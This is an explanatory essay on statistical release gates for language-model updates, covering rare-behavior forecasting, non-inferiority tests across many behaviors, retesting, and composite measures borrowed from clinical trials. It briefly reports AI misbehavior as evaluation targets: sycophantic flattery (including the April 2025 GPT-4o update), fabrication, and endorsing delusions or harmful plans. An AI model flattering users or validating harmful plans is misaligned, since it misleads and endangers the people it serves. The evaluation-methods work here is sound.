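In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the behavior. Even if no prompt in the test produces a failure, some are more likely to than others, and the largest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases.

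The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of prompts have elicitation probabilities above 1 in 10⁶, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have probabilities above 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time prompts become ten times rarer, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1.7 percent.

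Their main experiments used up to 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time. In most of these tests, they saved computation by measuring the probability of one specific sentence. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75 percent of the time.

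A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can warn a developer that a failure is coming, but it can't rule out a doubling of the failure rate. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two models that wrote attacks against the same target. They picked the better attacker 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the more frequent winner. They assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they give no uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts.

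No extrapolation can anticipate a kind of failure that is absent from the test and unrelated to anything in it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that a failure mode with frequency ε is absent from m test cases but present in N deployment cases:

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

With a frequency of 1 in 100,000, a test of 10,000 cases and a deployment of a million, this is about 90 percent.

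### Formally defined outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study far rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

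"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling looks for inputs that cause the output, while the other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates into its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat ordinary sampling. The tests used models with one, two or four layers and inputs made of independently drawn tokens, and the rare output was always a particular token being the model's top choice for the next token. The results may not carry over to real prompts, whose tokens are not independent, or to behaviors such as sycophancy, which have no such formal definition.

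Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same benchmark with the same restrictions. They find that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest events because it never finds an input that causes them. In a release gate, such a zero would look like perfect behavior. Their own method searches among activations instead of inputs. It generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, while an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more heavily. They describe their method as a diagnostic rather than a safety certification, and they have not tested it on models of modern size.

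Overestimating the risk is the cautious error when testing a single model. But when comparing a new model with an old one, overestimating the old model's rate of the behavior makes the regression look smaller and can let a bad model pass.

### Do these methods support a comparison of two models?

None of these studies shows that its method can support a non-inferiority claim. They measure how close an estimate comes to one model's true rate, but not how often a comparison of two estimates would pass a new model whose regression equals the margin. Estimation errors can be large enough to distort that comparison. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the method of Angell and colleagues underestimated the rate of harmful responses to one set of hateful requests by 44 percent on average. If an error of that size affected only the new model, a doubling of the true rate would look like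 a 12 percent increase.

The closest published evidence comes from OpenAI, which takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the candidate model write a new one. OpenAI uses the new responses to predict how often each behavior will occur, and after release it can compare these predictions with the rates in real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates in 60 comparisons covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Much of this correlation could arise because some behaviors are always more common than others.

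A more relevant comparison is with the assumption that a behavior's rate will not change. The simulation was a better predictor than the old model's production rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 cases where it changed less. The method therefore seems useful for spotting large shifts, but there is little evidence that it can detect the small ones that matter for a tight margin. It also doesn't make rare events more frequent, so 100,000 replayed conversations would contain only about ten events at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

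Developers could test importance sampling and reweighting as release gates on behaviors that are less rare. If a behavior occurs in about 1 in 1,000 responses, ordinary sampling of 100,000 responses per model measures each model's rate to within about 20 percent. With enough pairs of models whose true difference in rates is close to the margin, a developer could count how often each method passes a model that should fail.

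## What happens when every behavior must pass?

A new model that passes the test for excessive praise may still invent more facts or give worse advice about medicines than the old model, so a developer will usually want to check several behaviors before release. The simplest rule is to test each behavior separately and release the model only if it passes every test.

### Some behavior will always look worse

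Suppose a developer measures 20 behaviors, none of which has truly changed, and the sampling errors are independent. Each estimate of δ is about equally likely to fall above or below zero, so the chance that no behavior looks worse is about one in a million. The chance that at least one looks significantly worse at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 1,576 prompts per behavior, as in the praise example, the worst of the 20 estimates will on average show a regression of about 1.2 points.

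A gate that blocks any apparent worsening would therefore block almost every update, and one that blocks any statistically significant worsening would block nearly two thirds of harmless updates. The worst estimate also overstates the worsening, because the developer picked it for being extreme. Shrinking all the estimates toward a common value can partly correct this.

Chance is only part of the explanation, since an update can change many individual answers while the average hardly moves. In the preregistered study *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of models, ten times per model. Cacioli applied to each question an index from clinical psychology that divides a patient's change by its measurement error. A change in a question's share of correct answers counted as reliable if it exceeded 1.96 standard errors.

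| Update | Accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Some of these changes are probably noise. The index used one standard error for all questions, and for Llama a change of two runs in ten was enough to count as reliable. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, chance produces a change at least that large in about half of all comparisons. The paper also gives two different totals for Llama's changed questions, 426 and 591. For Qwen 3, randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many losses as the model showed. But the median change among Qwen's changed questions was nine runs out of ten, which is far too large to be noise.

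The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but declined in physics, while Qwen 3 declined in law and improved in the other three. A developer testing each subject separately would have seen a decline in both updates, although average accuracy rose. The study measured accuracy in models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is indirect evidence about flattery or tone in larger models.

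A gate that forbids any new failure on any prompt is unrealistic. Cacioli cites a method by Echterhoff and colleagues for reducing negative flips, which are correct answers that become wrong after an update. The method removed at most 40 percent of them. A workable gate has to limit the rate of each behavior instead.

### The intersection-union test

An intersection-union test passes a model only if the model passes every one of several separate tests. Its null hypothesis is that at least one behavior has regressed by at least its margin. Statisticians usually credit the test to a 1982 paper by Roger Berger. The earlier report version, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), applied it to upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colorfastness and flammability. Some of the measurements were continuous, others were counts,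 and some were probably correlated. A realistic joint model of all nine would have been very difficult to build, but testing each one separately was easy.

If each test has a false-pass rate of 2.5 percent, the whole gate's false-pass rate is also at most 2.5 percent, however many behaviors it includes. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the new model ought to fail because its true regression on some behavior j is at or beyond the margin for j.
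2. The gate releases the model only if it passes every test, including the one for j.
3. Passing every test can't be more likely than passing the test for j alone:

P(pass all) ≤ P(pass j) ≤ 0.025

The proof holds however the behaviors are related. Each added test gives a bad model another chance to fail, so the developer doesn't need a stricter error rate per test.

A correction for the number of tests is needed when any one significant result is enough. Suppose a developer announces an improvement if at least one of 20 independent capability tests shows a significant gain. If nothing has improved and each test has an error rate of 2.5 percent, the chance of a false announcement is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 percent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each test would then use a rate of 0.125 percent, which keeps the chance of a false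 announcement at or below 2.5 percent.

### A cautious rule near the margins

Berger showed that the false-pass rate can reach its limit when one behavior just fails its standard and all the others are very good. If several behaviors are at their margins, the rate is usually much lower. For two independent tests, *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives it as the square of the single-test rate, which here is 0.06 percent.

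This caution can also cause models that ought to pass to fail. In the praise example, a model with a true regression of 1 point, half the margin, passes 37 percent of the time. A model with such a regression on each of five independently tested behaviors passes all five tests less than 1 percent of the time, even though the developer has declared each regression tolerable.

Relaxing the individual tests can offset the power lost by requiring every behavior to pass. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) accepts this approach, but FDA generally rejected it in a draft of its guidance on trials with several endpoints because it weakens the assurance about each endpoint. FDA's position suits a release gate better. With two independent behaviors and an error rate of 15.8 percent per test, a bad model would pass 2.5 percent of the time if both regressions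 were exactly at the margin, but 15.8 percent of the time if only one behavior had regressed that far and the other were much better than before. The developer doesn't know which case applies, so only the unrelaxed tests guarantee the 2.5 percent limit.

### The price in power

When a model must pass every test, each added test increases the chance that a good model fails. If k tests are independent and each has power p, an unchanged model passes all of them with probability pᵏ.

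| Behaviors | Joint power at 80% each | Joint power at 90% each | Power each needs for 80% jointly | Prompts per behavior, relative to 80% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 51% | 73% | 93.3% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 96.0% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 98.0% | 2.1 |
| 12 | 7% | 28% | 98.3% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 99.0% | 2.3 |

The fourth column divides the acceptable 20 percent risk of a wrong block equally among the tests, which guarantees at least 80 percent joint power however the tests are correlated. The last column is more encouraging than the second because the number of prompts per behavior rises slowly as behaviors are added. In the praise example, a single test with 80 percent power needs about 1,180 prompts, and each of twelve tests needs about 2,510. If every behavior needs its own prompts, the twelve tests together need about 30,000.

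With twelve behaviors and 1,576 prompts per behavior, applying a Bonferroni correction to the gate would reduce an unchanged model's chance of passing from 28 percent to about half a percent.

These figures assume that nothing has changed, which is unrealistic for an update. Suppose instead that the true differences on the twelve behaviors scatter around zero with a standard deviation of half a point, so that almost all are well inside the 2-point margin. With 2,510 prompts per behavior, the model passes all twelve tests only about 43 percent of the time. Raising this to 80 percent takes about 4,600 prompts per behavior.

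A single weak test can also greatly reduce the power of the whole gate. If eleven tests have 98.3 percent power and the twelfth has 30 percent, joint power is about 25 percent. FDA notes that when a trial is large enough for its most difficult endpoint, the other endpoints may have more power than they need. A language model developer can instead collect additional prompts for only the behaviors that need them.

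Vaccine trials show that many non-inferiority tests can all succeed when the samples are large enough for the margins. *Safety and Immunogenicity of a 23-Valent Pneumococcal Polysaccharide Vaccine* reports a trial that compared antibody responses to 23 types of pneumococcus in 1,199 people given the new vaccine and 600 given an established one. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the new vaccine was non-inferior on all 23 types and significantly better on 12. At a response rate of 80 percent, that margin is about five standard errors, so each test was almost certain to succeed if the vaccines were equally good.

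### How correlation changes joint power

If the sampling errors of the tests are positively correlated, a model that passes one test is more likely to pass the others. Joint power is the probability that every test statistic exceeds its threshold. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* calculates it by treating the statistics as jointly normal, with a matrix of the correlations between them. For twelve tests with 90 percent power each, joint power is 28 percent if the tests are independent, about 57 percent if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 90 percent if they are perfectly correlated.

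The relevant correlation is between the tests' sampling errors, and it arises mainly when the tests share prompts or responses. If a grader checks the same responses for praise and for uncritical agreement, an unlucky sample can make both behaviors look worse than they are. The errors are independent when each behavior is tested on its own independently drawn prompts, even if one change in training worsened both behaviors.

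Sharing responses can therefore raise joint power and save computation, but only if the prompts suit every behavior. A request for feedback on a poem may reveal excessive praise but will seldom reveal an invented medical fact. Developers rarely know the correlations precisely before a test, so it is safer to assume independence when planning and treat any power gained from correlation as a bonus.

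### Spotify's decision framework

Online product experiments raise the same problem. Spotify compares a changed version of its service with the existing one on many measures, which it calls metrics. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the company's rule for deciding whether to release a change. It uses four types of metrics:

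- Success metrics should improve, and at least one must do so significantly. In their example, the metric is minutes of music played.
- Guardrail metrics must all pass a non-inferiority test. The example is minutes of podcasts played, in case the additional music listening comes at the expense of podcasts.
- Deterioration metrics must not worsen significantly. They include the success and guardrail metrics, as well as others such as the share of users whose app crashes.
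- Quality metrics check the experiment itself, for example whether users were split between the two versions in the planned proportions.

For a language model, success might mean fewer coding errors, and the guardrails might be the rates of flattery and hallucination. A quality check might compare the two models' shares of missing responses.

Because one success is enough, the rule divides the error rate α by the number of success metrics, S. All the guardrails have to pass, so each keeps the full α. With G guardrails and an acceptable risk β of wrongly blocking a good change, Schultzberg and colleagues design each success and guardrail test for a power of

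1 − β / (G + 1)

The additional 1 accounts for the requirement that a success metric improve. Deterioration and quality tests can also block a good change through false alarms, so the full rule requires slightly more power per test and a lower false alarm rate for those tests.

They simulated 100,000 experiments per setting, with five success metrics, five guardrails, two further deterioration metrics and two quality metrics. The next table shows how often the rule released a change that truly improved the success metrics without harming the guardrails. The target was 80 percent.

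| Design | Independent metrics | Metrics correlated at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26% | 62% |
| Stricter error rates only | 32% | 76% |
| Error rates and power corrected | 86% | 95% |

Most of the loss came from the guardrails. Without the power correction, all five passed in 33 percent of experiments if the metrics were independent and in 77 percent if they were highly correlated. With the correction, the figures were 87 and 97 percent. The corrected design overshoots its target because it allows for the worst possible correlations. A refinement that estimates the effective number of independent tests would reduce the number of prompts by only about 5 percent for twelve behaviors with pairwise correlations of 0.5.

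The power correction protects good changes from being blocked. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?*, an explanation for users of its testing software, instead presents it as protection against missing a real regression, but α already limits that risk.

The deterioration tests are harder to justify for a developer that has chosen its margins carefully. Schultzberg and colleagues include them partly to guard against margins that are too wide, but in a large test they can block a release over a regression that the margin allows. With 25,000 prompts, 6 percent of them discordant, a true regression of half a percentage point will be statistically significant about 90 percent of the time, even if the developer has decided that 2 points are acceptable. It makes more sense for a significant worsening to trigger a review than to block the release automatically.

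### Gating fewer behaviors, or gating them differently

If each test has 90 percent power, reducing the list from twelve behaviors to four raises the joint power from 28 to 66 percent. But a behavior left off the list is unprotected, as sycophancy was in OpenAI's launch process for the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Schultzberg and colleagues report that Spotify's experimenters hesitate to include some guardrails because the required samples are too large. If decision makers still consult those metrics informally, leaving them out of the rule only makes the risk harder to manage.

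A developer can use a weaker rule for the remaining behaviors and block the model only if the lower end of the interval for δ is above the margin. This rule almost never blocks an unchanged model, so it barely reduces joint power. With a margin of 2 points and 1,576 prompts, 6 percent of them discordant, it detects a 4-point regression about 90 percent of the time. It misses most regressions near the margin, because the burden of proof is again on whoever suspects a problem. The rule suits mild behaviors but not those that could seriously harm users.

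A developer can also set wider margins for less severe behaviors. Suppose eight of the twelve behaviors are mild enough to justify a margin of 3 points instead of 2. With the original 1,576 prompts per behavior, joint power rises from 28 to about 65 percent, almost as much as if the developer had removed those eight tests. But Spotify warns that loose margins give false confidence, and that tight ones block most experiments and give teams an incentive to remove the guardrail.

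Pooling related behaviors leaves fewer tests, each with more data. If four forms of sycophancy have 1,576 prompts each, the average of the four differences has half the standard error of one. But the average dilutes a regression confined to one form. If the model accepts false claims 4 points more often and the other three forms don't change, the average rises by 1 point. The upper limit is about 1.6 points, so the model passes at a margin of 2. Pooling also lets improvements offset regressions, so it is reasonable only if the behaviors do similar harm and the developer would accept an increase in one in exchange for an equal decrease in another.

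The gate could instead allow one failure. Regulators have shown some flexibility of this kind with vaccines. According to *Pneumococcal Vaccination as Cardiovascular and Cardiorespiratory Prevention in Adults with Heart Disease*, a vaccine against 20 types of pneumococcus met its non-inferiority criteria for 19 of them in adults aged 60 or older. It narrowly missed for the remaining type but still produced a functional immune response to it. The vaccine is authorized for adults.

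If each test has 90 percent power, allowing any one failure in twelve would raise an unchanged model's chance of passing from 28 to 66 percent. But a model with a catastrophic regression on one behavior could then pass 31 percent of the time, by passing the other eleven tests. A safer exception would require the failed behavior's upper limit to stay below a second boundary on harm, such as 3 points when the margin is 2.

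Any such exception has to distinguish an uncertain result from demonstrated harm. In a trial of the same vaccine in infants, six types missed one of the non-inferiority criteria. For one of them, the entire confidence interval lay beyond the 10-point margin. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Routine Childhood Immunization* therefore assumed that the vaccine was 50 percent less effective against that type and 25 percent less effective against the other five.

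### Retesting until a pass

Repeating only the failed tests seems to recover power with little extra testing. In a gate of twelve tests with 90 percent power each, an unchanged model fails 1.2 tests on average, usually by chance. Repeating each failed test once, with fresh prompts, raises the model's chance of passing all twelve from 28 to 89 percent.

A behavior that has truly regressed also gets another chance. If the regression equals the margin, the probability of at least one pass in r independent attempts is

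1 − 0.975ʳ

| Attempts allowed per behavior | Unchanged model passes all twelve | Regression at the margin passes its test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 89% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 99% | 7.3% |
| 5 | over 99% | 11.9% |
| 10 | over 99% | 22.4% |

After 28 attempts, the regression is more likely than not to have passed at least once. A developer who keeps retesting until everything passes will eventually release almost any model near its margins, and a report of only the final results will look normal.

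Planned retesting avoids this by allowing two attempts per behavior, each with a false-pass rate of 1.25 percent, so that the two together stay within 2.5 percent. With 1,576 prompts per attempt, an unchanged model passes all twelve behaviors about 74 percent of the time. On average, about two behaviors need a second attempt, which raises the total number of prompts by 16 percent. If the same total were used for a single, larger test of each behavior, an unchanged model would pass all twelve only about 46 percent of the time. Retesting is more efficient because the additional prompts go to the behaviors whose results are still in doubt.

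The second attempt needs newly sampled prompts. If the model failed because the first sample happened to contain too many prompts it handles badly, generating new responses to the same prompts will mostly reproduce the failure.

Testing many candidates raises the chance of a false pass in the same way. Suppose a developer trains ten versions, each with one regression exactly at the margin and no other problem, tests them on separate samples and releases the first that passes. Each version has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes can reach about 22 percent. A new, independent test of the selected version before release brings the chance of releasing a bad model back to 2.5 percent or less, provided the developer doesn't try another version if that test fails.

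## Can one composite verdict replace many tests?

A gate of twelve separate tests often blocks a good model, because each test is another chance to fail. A composite test instead uses one verdict for each prompt on which model gave the better response overall, and tests those verdicts together.

### The win ratio

Heart trials often measure the time until a patient's first bad event, either death or a hospital stay. Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012), in *The win ratio*, objected that the first event is often the less important one. In PARTNER, a trial of heart valves implanted through a catheter, 61 of 358 patients died after being readmitted to hospital, and a first-event analysis leaves out those deaths.

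The win ratio pairs a patient on the new treatment with one on the old:

1. Compare the two on the most serious outcome, such as death. If one did better, that patient wins the pair.
2. If they tie, compare them on the next most serious outcome, and so on down the list.
3. If they tie on every outcome, count the pair as a tie.
4. Divide the new treatment's wins by its losses.

A ratio above 1 favors the new treatment. Finkelstein and Schoenfeld had published a test based on such comparisons in 1999, but it gave a P value without estimating the size of the effect.

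Two models' responses to the same prompt form a natural pair. In the invented example below, dangerous validation means endorsing a delusion or a harmful plan. A win on that outcome means only the old model did this.

| Outcome, worst first | New model wins | New model loses | Still tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous validation | 5 | 8 | 987 |
| Fabrication | 60 | 40 | 887 |
| Tone | 250 | 180 | 457 |
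| Total | 315 | 228 | 457 |

The win ratio is 315/228, or 1.38. With W wins and L losses on separate prompts, the ends of its 95 percent interval are

(W / L) × exp(±1.96 × √(1/W + 1/L))

which gives 1.17 to 1.64. The new model is clearly ahead overall, although it did worse than the old one on the most serious outcome.

### What to do with ties

The win ratio ignores the 457 tied prompts. The net benefit, which *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) defines for matched pairs, divides by all n prompts, and the win odds give half of each tie to each side. With T ties,

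net benefit = (W − L) / n

win odds = (W + T/2) / (L + T/2)

Here the net benefit is 8.7 percentage points and the win odds are 1.19. A positive net benefit favors the new model, which is the opposite of the sign convention for δ.

If the developer counts only large differences in tone, wins on that outcome fall from 250 to 25 and losses from 180 to 18, as the next table shows.

| | Any difference in tone counts | Only large differences count |
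|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses and ties | 315, 228, 457 | 90, 66, 844 |
| Win ratio (95% interval) | 1.38 (1.17 to 1.64) | 1.36 (0.99 to 1.87) |
| Net benefit | 8.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Win odds | 1.19 | 1.05 |

The stricter tie rule hardly changes the win ratio, but it reduces the new model's excess of wins over losses from 87 prompts to 24. The interval widens enough to include 1, so the result is no longer significant.

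Statisticians disagree about which measure is best. *Success-Odds* (2020) argues that the definition must include ties and recommends the win odds. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) also prefers the win odds when ties are common. In *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (2024), Pocock, Gregson and colleagues find that the win odds offer little insight and advise reporting the win ratio with the net benefit. For a release decision, the net benefit is the easiest to interpret because it can be read as a number of prompts.

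### Ranking whole outcomes

Evans, Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)*, start from the patient's whole experience. Their generic scale has five categories: benefit without adverse effects, benefit with some, survival with neither benefit nor adverse effects, survival with adverse effects only, and death. The analyst then estimates the probability that a randomly chosen patient on the new treatment has a better outcome than one on the old, counting ties as half:

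P(better) = (W + T/2) / (W + L + T)

In the 1,000-prompt example, this probability is 54 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 52 to 57 percent. Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025), in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, note that it is closely related to the net benefit, which equals twice this probability minus one for the same set of comparisons.

Ranking whole outcomes lets the developer decide how faults combine. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* points out that under the win ratio's usual rules, no number of lower-ranked events can outweigh a higher-ranked one. A response with one small fabrication therefore always loses to a response that is accurate but rude, condescending and full of flattery. A developer who thinks the second response is worse can rank whole outcomes instead and put it in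 a lower category. Hamasaki and colleagues cite a survey in which clinicians considered three kinds of nonfatal problem about equally important but thought several problems were worse than one. The researchers' scales therefore count the nonfatal problems and rank death as the worst outcome.

Comparisons of language models already use part of this method. Chatbot Arena's win rate estimates how often people prefer one model's responses to another's. But the voters follow no agreed order of severity, so a model may win for its accuracy or its charm. The evidence below on severity orders comes from clinical trials and applies to language models only by analogy.

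### What a composite gains

A composite can detect an overall effect that is too small to show in any one outcome. Hamasaki and colleagues reanalyzed ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral remdesivir in patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Remdesivir did slightly better than placebo on deaths, mechanical ventilation and other serious adverse events, but none of these differences was significant on its own. On a four-level scale combining them, the chance of a better outcome with remdesivir was 53.3 percent (95 percent interval 50.8 to 55.9).

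The composite also reflects which faults occur together. Suppose a model fabricates in 10 percent of its responses and has a bad tone in 10 percent. Then 90 percent of its responses have neither fault if the two always coincide, but only 80 percent do if they never coincide. Separate tests of the two rates can't distinguish these cases, but a ranking of whole responses can.

Ranking outcomes by severity can highlight the most important result. In the PARTNER trial, the catheter valve had a net benefit of 26.8 points, and differences in mortality accounted for 18.6 of them.

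### When tone outweighs danger

In the 1,000-prompt example, dangerous validation contributes −0.3 points to the net benefit, fabrication +2.0 and tone +7.0. Tone is last in the order but supplies about four fifths of the net benefit. The order determines which outcome decides each prompt, but every decided prompt counts equally, so a better-toned response on one prompt cancels out the endorsement of a harmful plan on another. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) lists this equal weighting among the method's faults.

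The result could hide a much larger regression. If 39 of the tied prompts became losses on dangerous validation, the new model would have 47 losses and 5 wins on that outcome, a regression of 4.2 points. Its overall win ratio would still be 1.18 and significantly above 1.

Two heart trials show the same pattern:

- TRILUMINATE tested a device that repairs a leaking heart valve in 350 patients. The win ratio was 1.48, but the net benefit was +0.8 points for death or valve surgery, −3.0 for hospitalization and +14.4 for a questionnaire about symptoms and daily life. The patients knew which treatment they had received, which may have influenced their answers.
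- DAPA-MI tested the drug dapagliflozin in 4,017 patients after a heart attack. There were too few deaths and heart failure hospitalizations for the planned analysis, so the investigators switched to a list of seven outcomes that ended with weight loss. The win ratio was 1.34. Weight loss contributed almost 5 points of net benefit, and none of the four most serious outcomes contributed more than 0.3 points in either direction.

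Pocock and colleagues doubt that the DAPA-MI result showed a meaningful benefit. Developers of language models could easily mistake a composite result for a meaningful benefit in the same way, because differences in tone are common and could outweigh rare dangerous responses.

A composite that shows no overall difference can also hide a harm. In DORI-05, a trial of two antibiotics for urinary tract infections, 6.1 percent of patients on doripenem had infectious complications, compared with 1.3 percent on levofloxacin. Doripenem also had fewer treatment failures, 21.7 percent compared with 30.2 percent. Hamasaki and colleagues estimated the chance of a better overall outcome with doripenem at 51.0 percent, not significantly different from 50 percent. That may be a fair summary of the trade-off, but a reader of this figure alone would miss both effects.

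Hamasaki and colleagues recommend analyzing every component as well as the composite. They also suggest partial credit, which gives each category a grade from 0 to 100 and compares the average grades. A dangerous response can then count for more than a rude one, but the developer has to choose the weights, as it would for a Bayesian decision rule.

### Who decides the order?

Suppose a new model and an old one differ on 160 of 1,000 prompts. On 100 of them, only the new model fabricates something, but it has the better tone. On the other 60, the reverse is true. If fabrication is compared first, the new model's win ratio is 60/100, or 0.6. If tone is compared first, it is 100/60, or 1.67.

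Few people would rank tone above fabrication, but other choices are less obvious. A fabricated dose of a medicine may be worse than mild encouragement of a bad plan. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* reports that patients and physicians rank outcomes differently, and that most trials have relied on clinicians to set the order. Even specialists can be unsure of the order. The investigators in ATTRibute-CM, a trial of a drug for a heart muscle disease, changed it twice while the trial was running.

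The order matters only for prompts on which two outcomes point in opposite directions. The developer can therefore fix one order in advance and also report the result under every other reasonable order. Three outcomes allow at most six orders in total.

The same stated order can also give an outcome different weight in different tests. *Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (2026) explains that a lower-ranked outcome counts only for pairs that tie on every outcome above it, and the number of such pairs depends partly on measurement noise. If a grader wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless responses as dangerous, independently for each model, false alarms alone will decide about 95 of 1,000 prompts at the first step, effectively at random. Those prompts never reach the comparison of fabrications.

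### Three models that beat one another

Pairwise comparisons can also produce a cycle. In this example, the numbers are severity categories, so lower is better:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A developer could replace B with A, then A with C, then C with B, each time with a win ratio of 2, and end up back at B.

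All three models have one response in each category, so their behavior rates are identical. If the analyst compared every response from one model with every response from another, as most medical analyses do with patients, each win ratio would be 1. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) warns that the choice of pairs can change which treatment an analysis recommends. Matching by prompt shows how often users would get a better answer to the same request, but a release gate also has to check whether bad responses have become more common, which matching doesn't show.

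A tie rule can create a cycle even on a single prompt. Suppose responses A, B and C contain 0, 1 and 2 fabrications, a difference of one counts as a tie, and the better tone breaks ties. If C has the best tone and A the worst, B beats A and C beats B on tone, but A beats C on fabrications. Comparing average grades can't produce a cycle if every response has a fixed grade and all the models answer the same prompts.

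### A tie-break that rewards shorter treatment

Evans and colleagues also proposed RADAR, a version of outcome ranking for trials of antibiotic use. If two patients have the same clinical outcome, the one who took antibiotics for fewer days ranks higher. This is meant to reward shorter treatment, which slows the spread of resistance, without putting it ahead of a patient's health.

In their worked example, 13 patients follow a new strategy and 13 the old one. The chance of a better rank under the new strategy is 64.8 percent. But each group has four successes without adverse effects, five successes with them and four failures, so the new strategy's entire advantage comes from shorter treatment.

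The tie-break can even outweigh a large loss in cures. Suppose the long course cures 90 percent of patients, the short course cures 50 percent, and every patient on the short course takes antibiotics for fewer days. The short course wins whenever its patient is cured, and also when neither patient is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The short course therefore has the better rank in 55 percent of comparisons, even though it fails five times as many patients.

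*Rethinking non-inferiority* (Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result from real trial data. *DOOR/RADAR* (Phillips, Morris and Walker, 2015) looked at two trials in which shorter treatment had failed to show non-inferiority, and under RADAR shorter treatment would have passed in both. Quartagno and colleagues also object that the method assumes shorter treatment is beneficial instead of measuring the benefit.

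*Response Adjusted for Days of Antibiotic Risk (RADAR)* (2017) tested the method's sensitivity by adding simulated deaths to one group of a pneumonia trial. The conventional analysis no longer showed non-inferiority once that group's mortality was 12.5 percent higher. RADAR still showed superiority until mortality was 25 percent higher with eight outcome categories, or 50 percent higher with five.

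Evans and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that a patient with a worse clinical outcome can never outrank one with a better outcome, and that analysts should examine each component and can reduce the influence of antibiotic use. The first point is true of each pair of patients, but the overall result can still be bad, as the 55 percent example shows. The second helps only if a bad result on one component can change the decision. The *Study protocol for a randomized clinical trial to assess 7 versus 14-days* of antibiotics for a bloodstream infection uses RADAR for its primary outcome, but also calls for reporting mortality and a ranking without the duration tie-break.

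The equivalent for a language model would be to break ties by cost or length. If the new model's responses were always shorter, all 457 ties in the 1,000-prompt example would become wins, and its chance of a better response would rise from 54 to 77 percent without any change in dangerous validation, fabrication or tone.

### Setting a margin for a composite

Evans and colleagues designed RADAR to test superiority, which avoids the need for a non-inferiority margin and can require fewer patients. One planned trial of short antibiotic courses for children with pneumonia went from 800 participants to 360 after its designers replaced a non-inferiority test with RADAR. But part of that reduction comes from counting shorter treatment as an advantage, which a short course has by design.

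The new model passes a non-inferiority test on the net benefit if the lower end of the 95 percent interval is above −M, where M is the margin. For the chance of a better response, the equivalent threshold is 50 percent minus M/2, so a margin of 6 points on the net benefit corresponds to a threshold of 47 percent.

Pocock and colleagues say that a non-inferiority trial using the win ratio needs an appropriate margin, but they leave the method for a later paper. A margin on this scale is difficult to choose because its meaning depends on the number of ties. If u is the share of prompts that are not tied, a win ratio of R corresponds to

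net benefit = u × (R − 1) / (R + 1)

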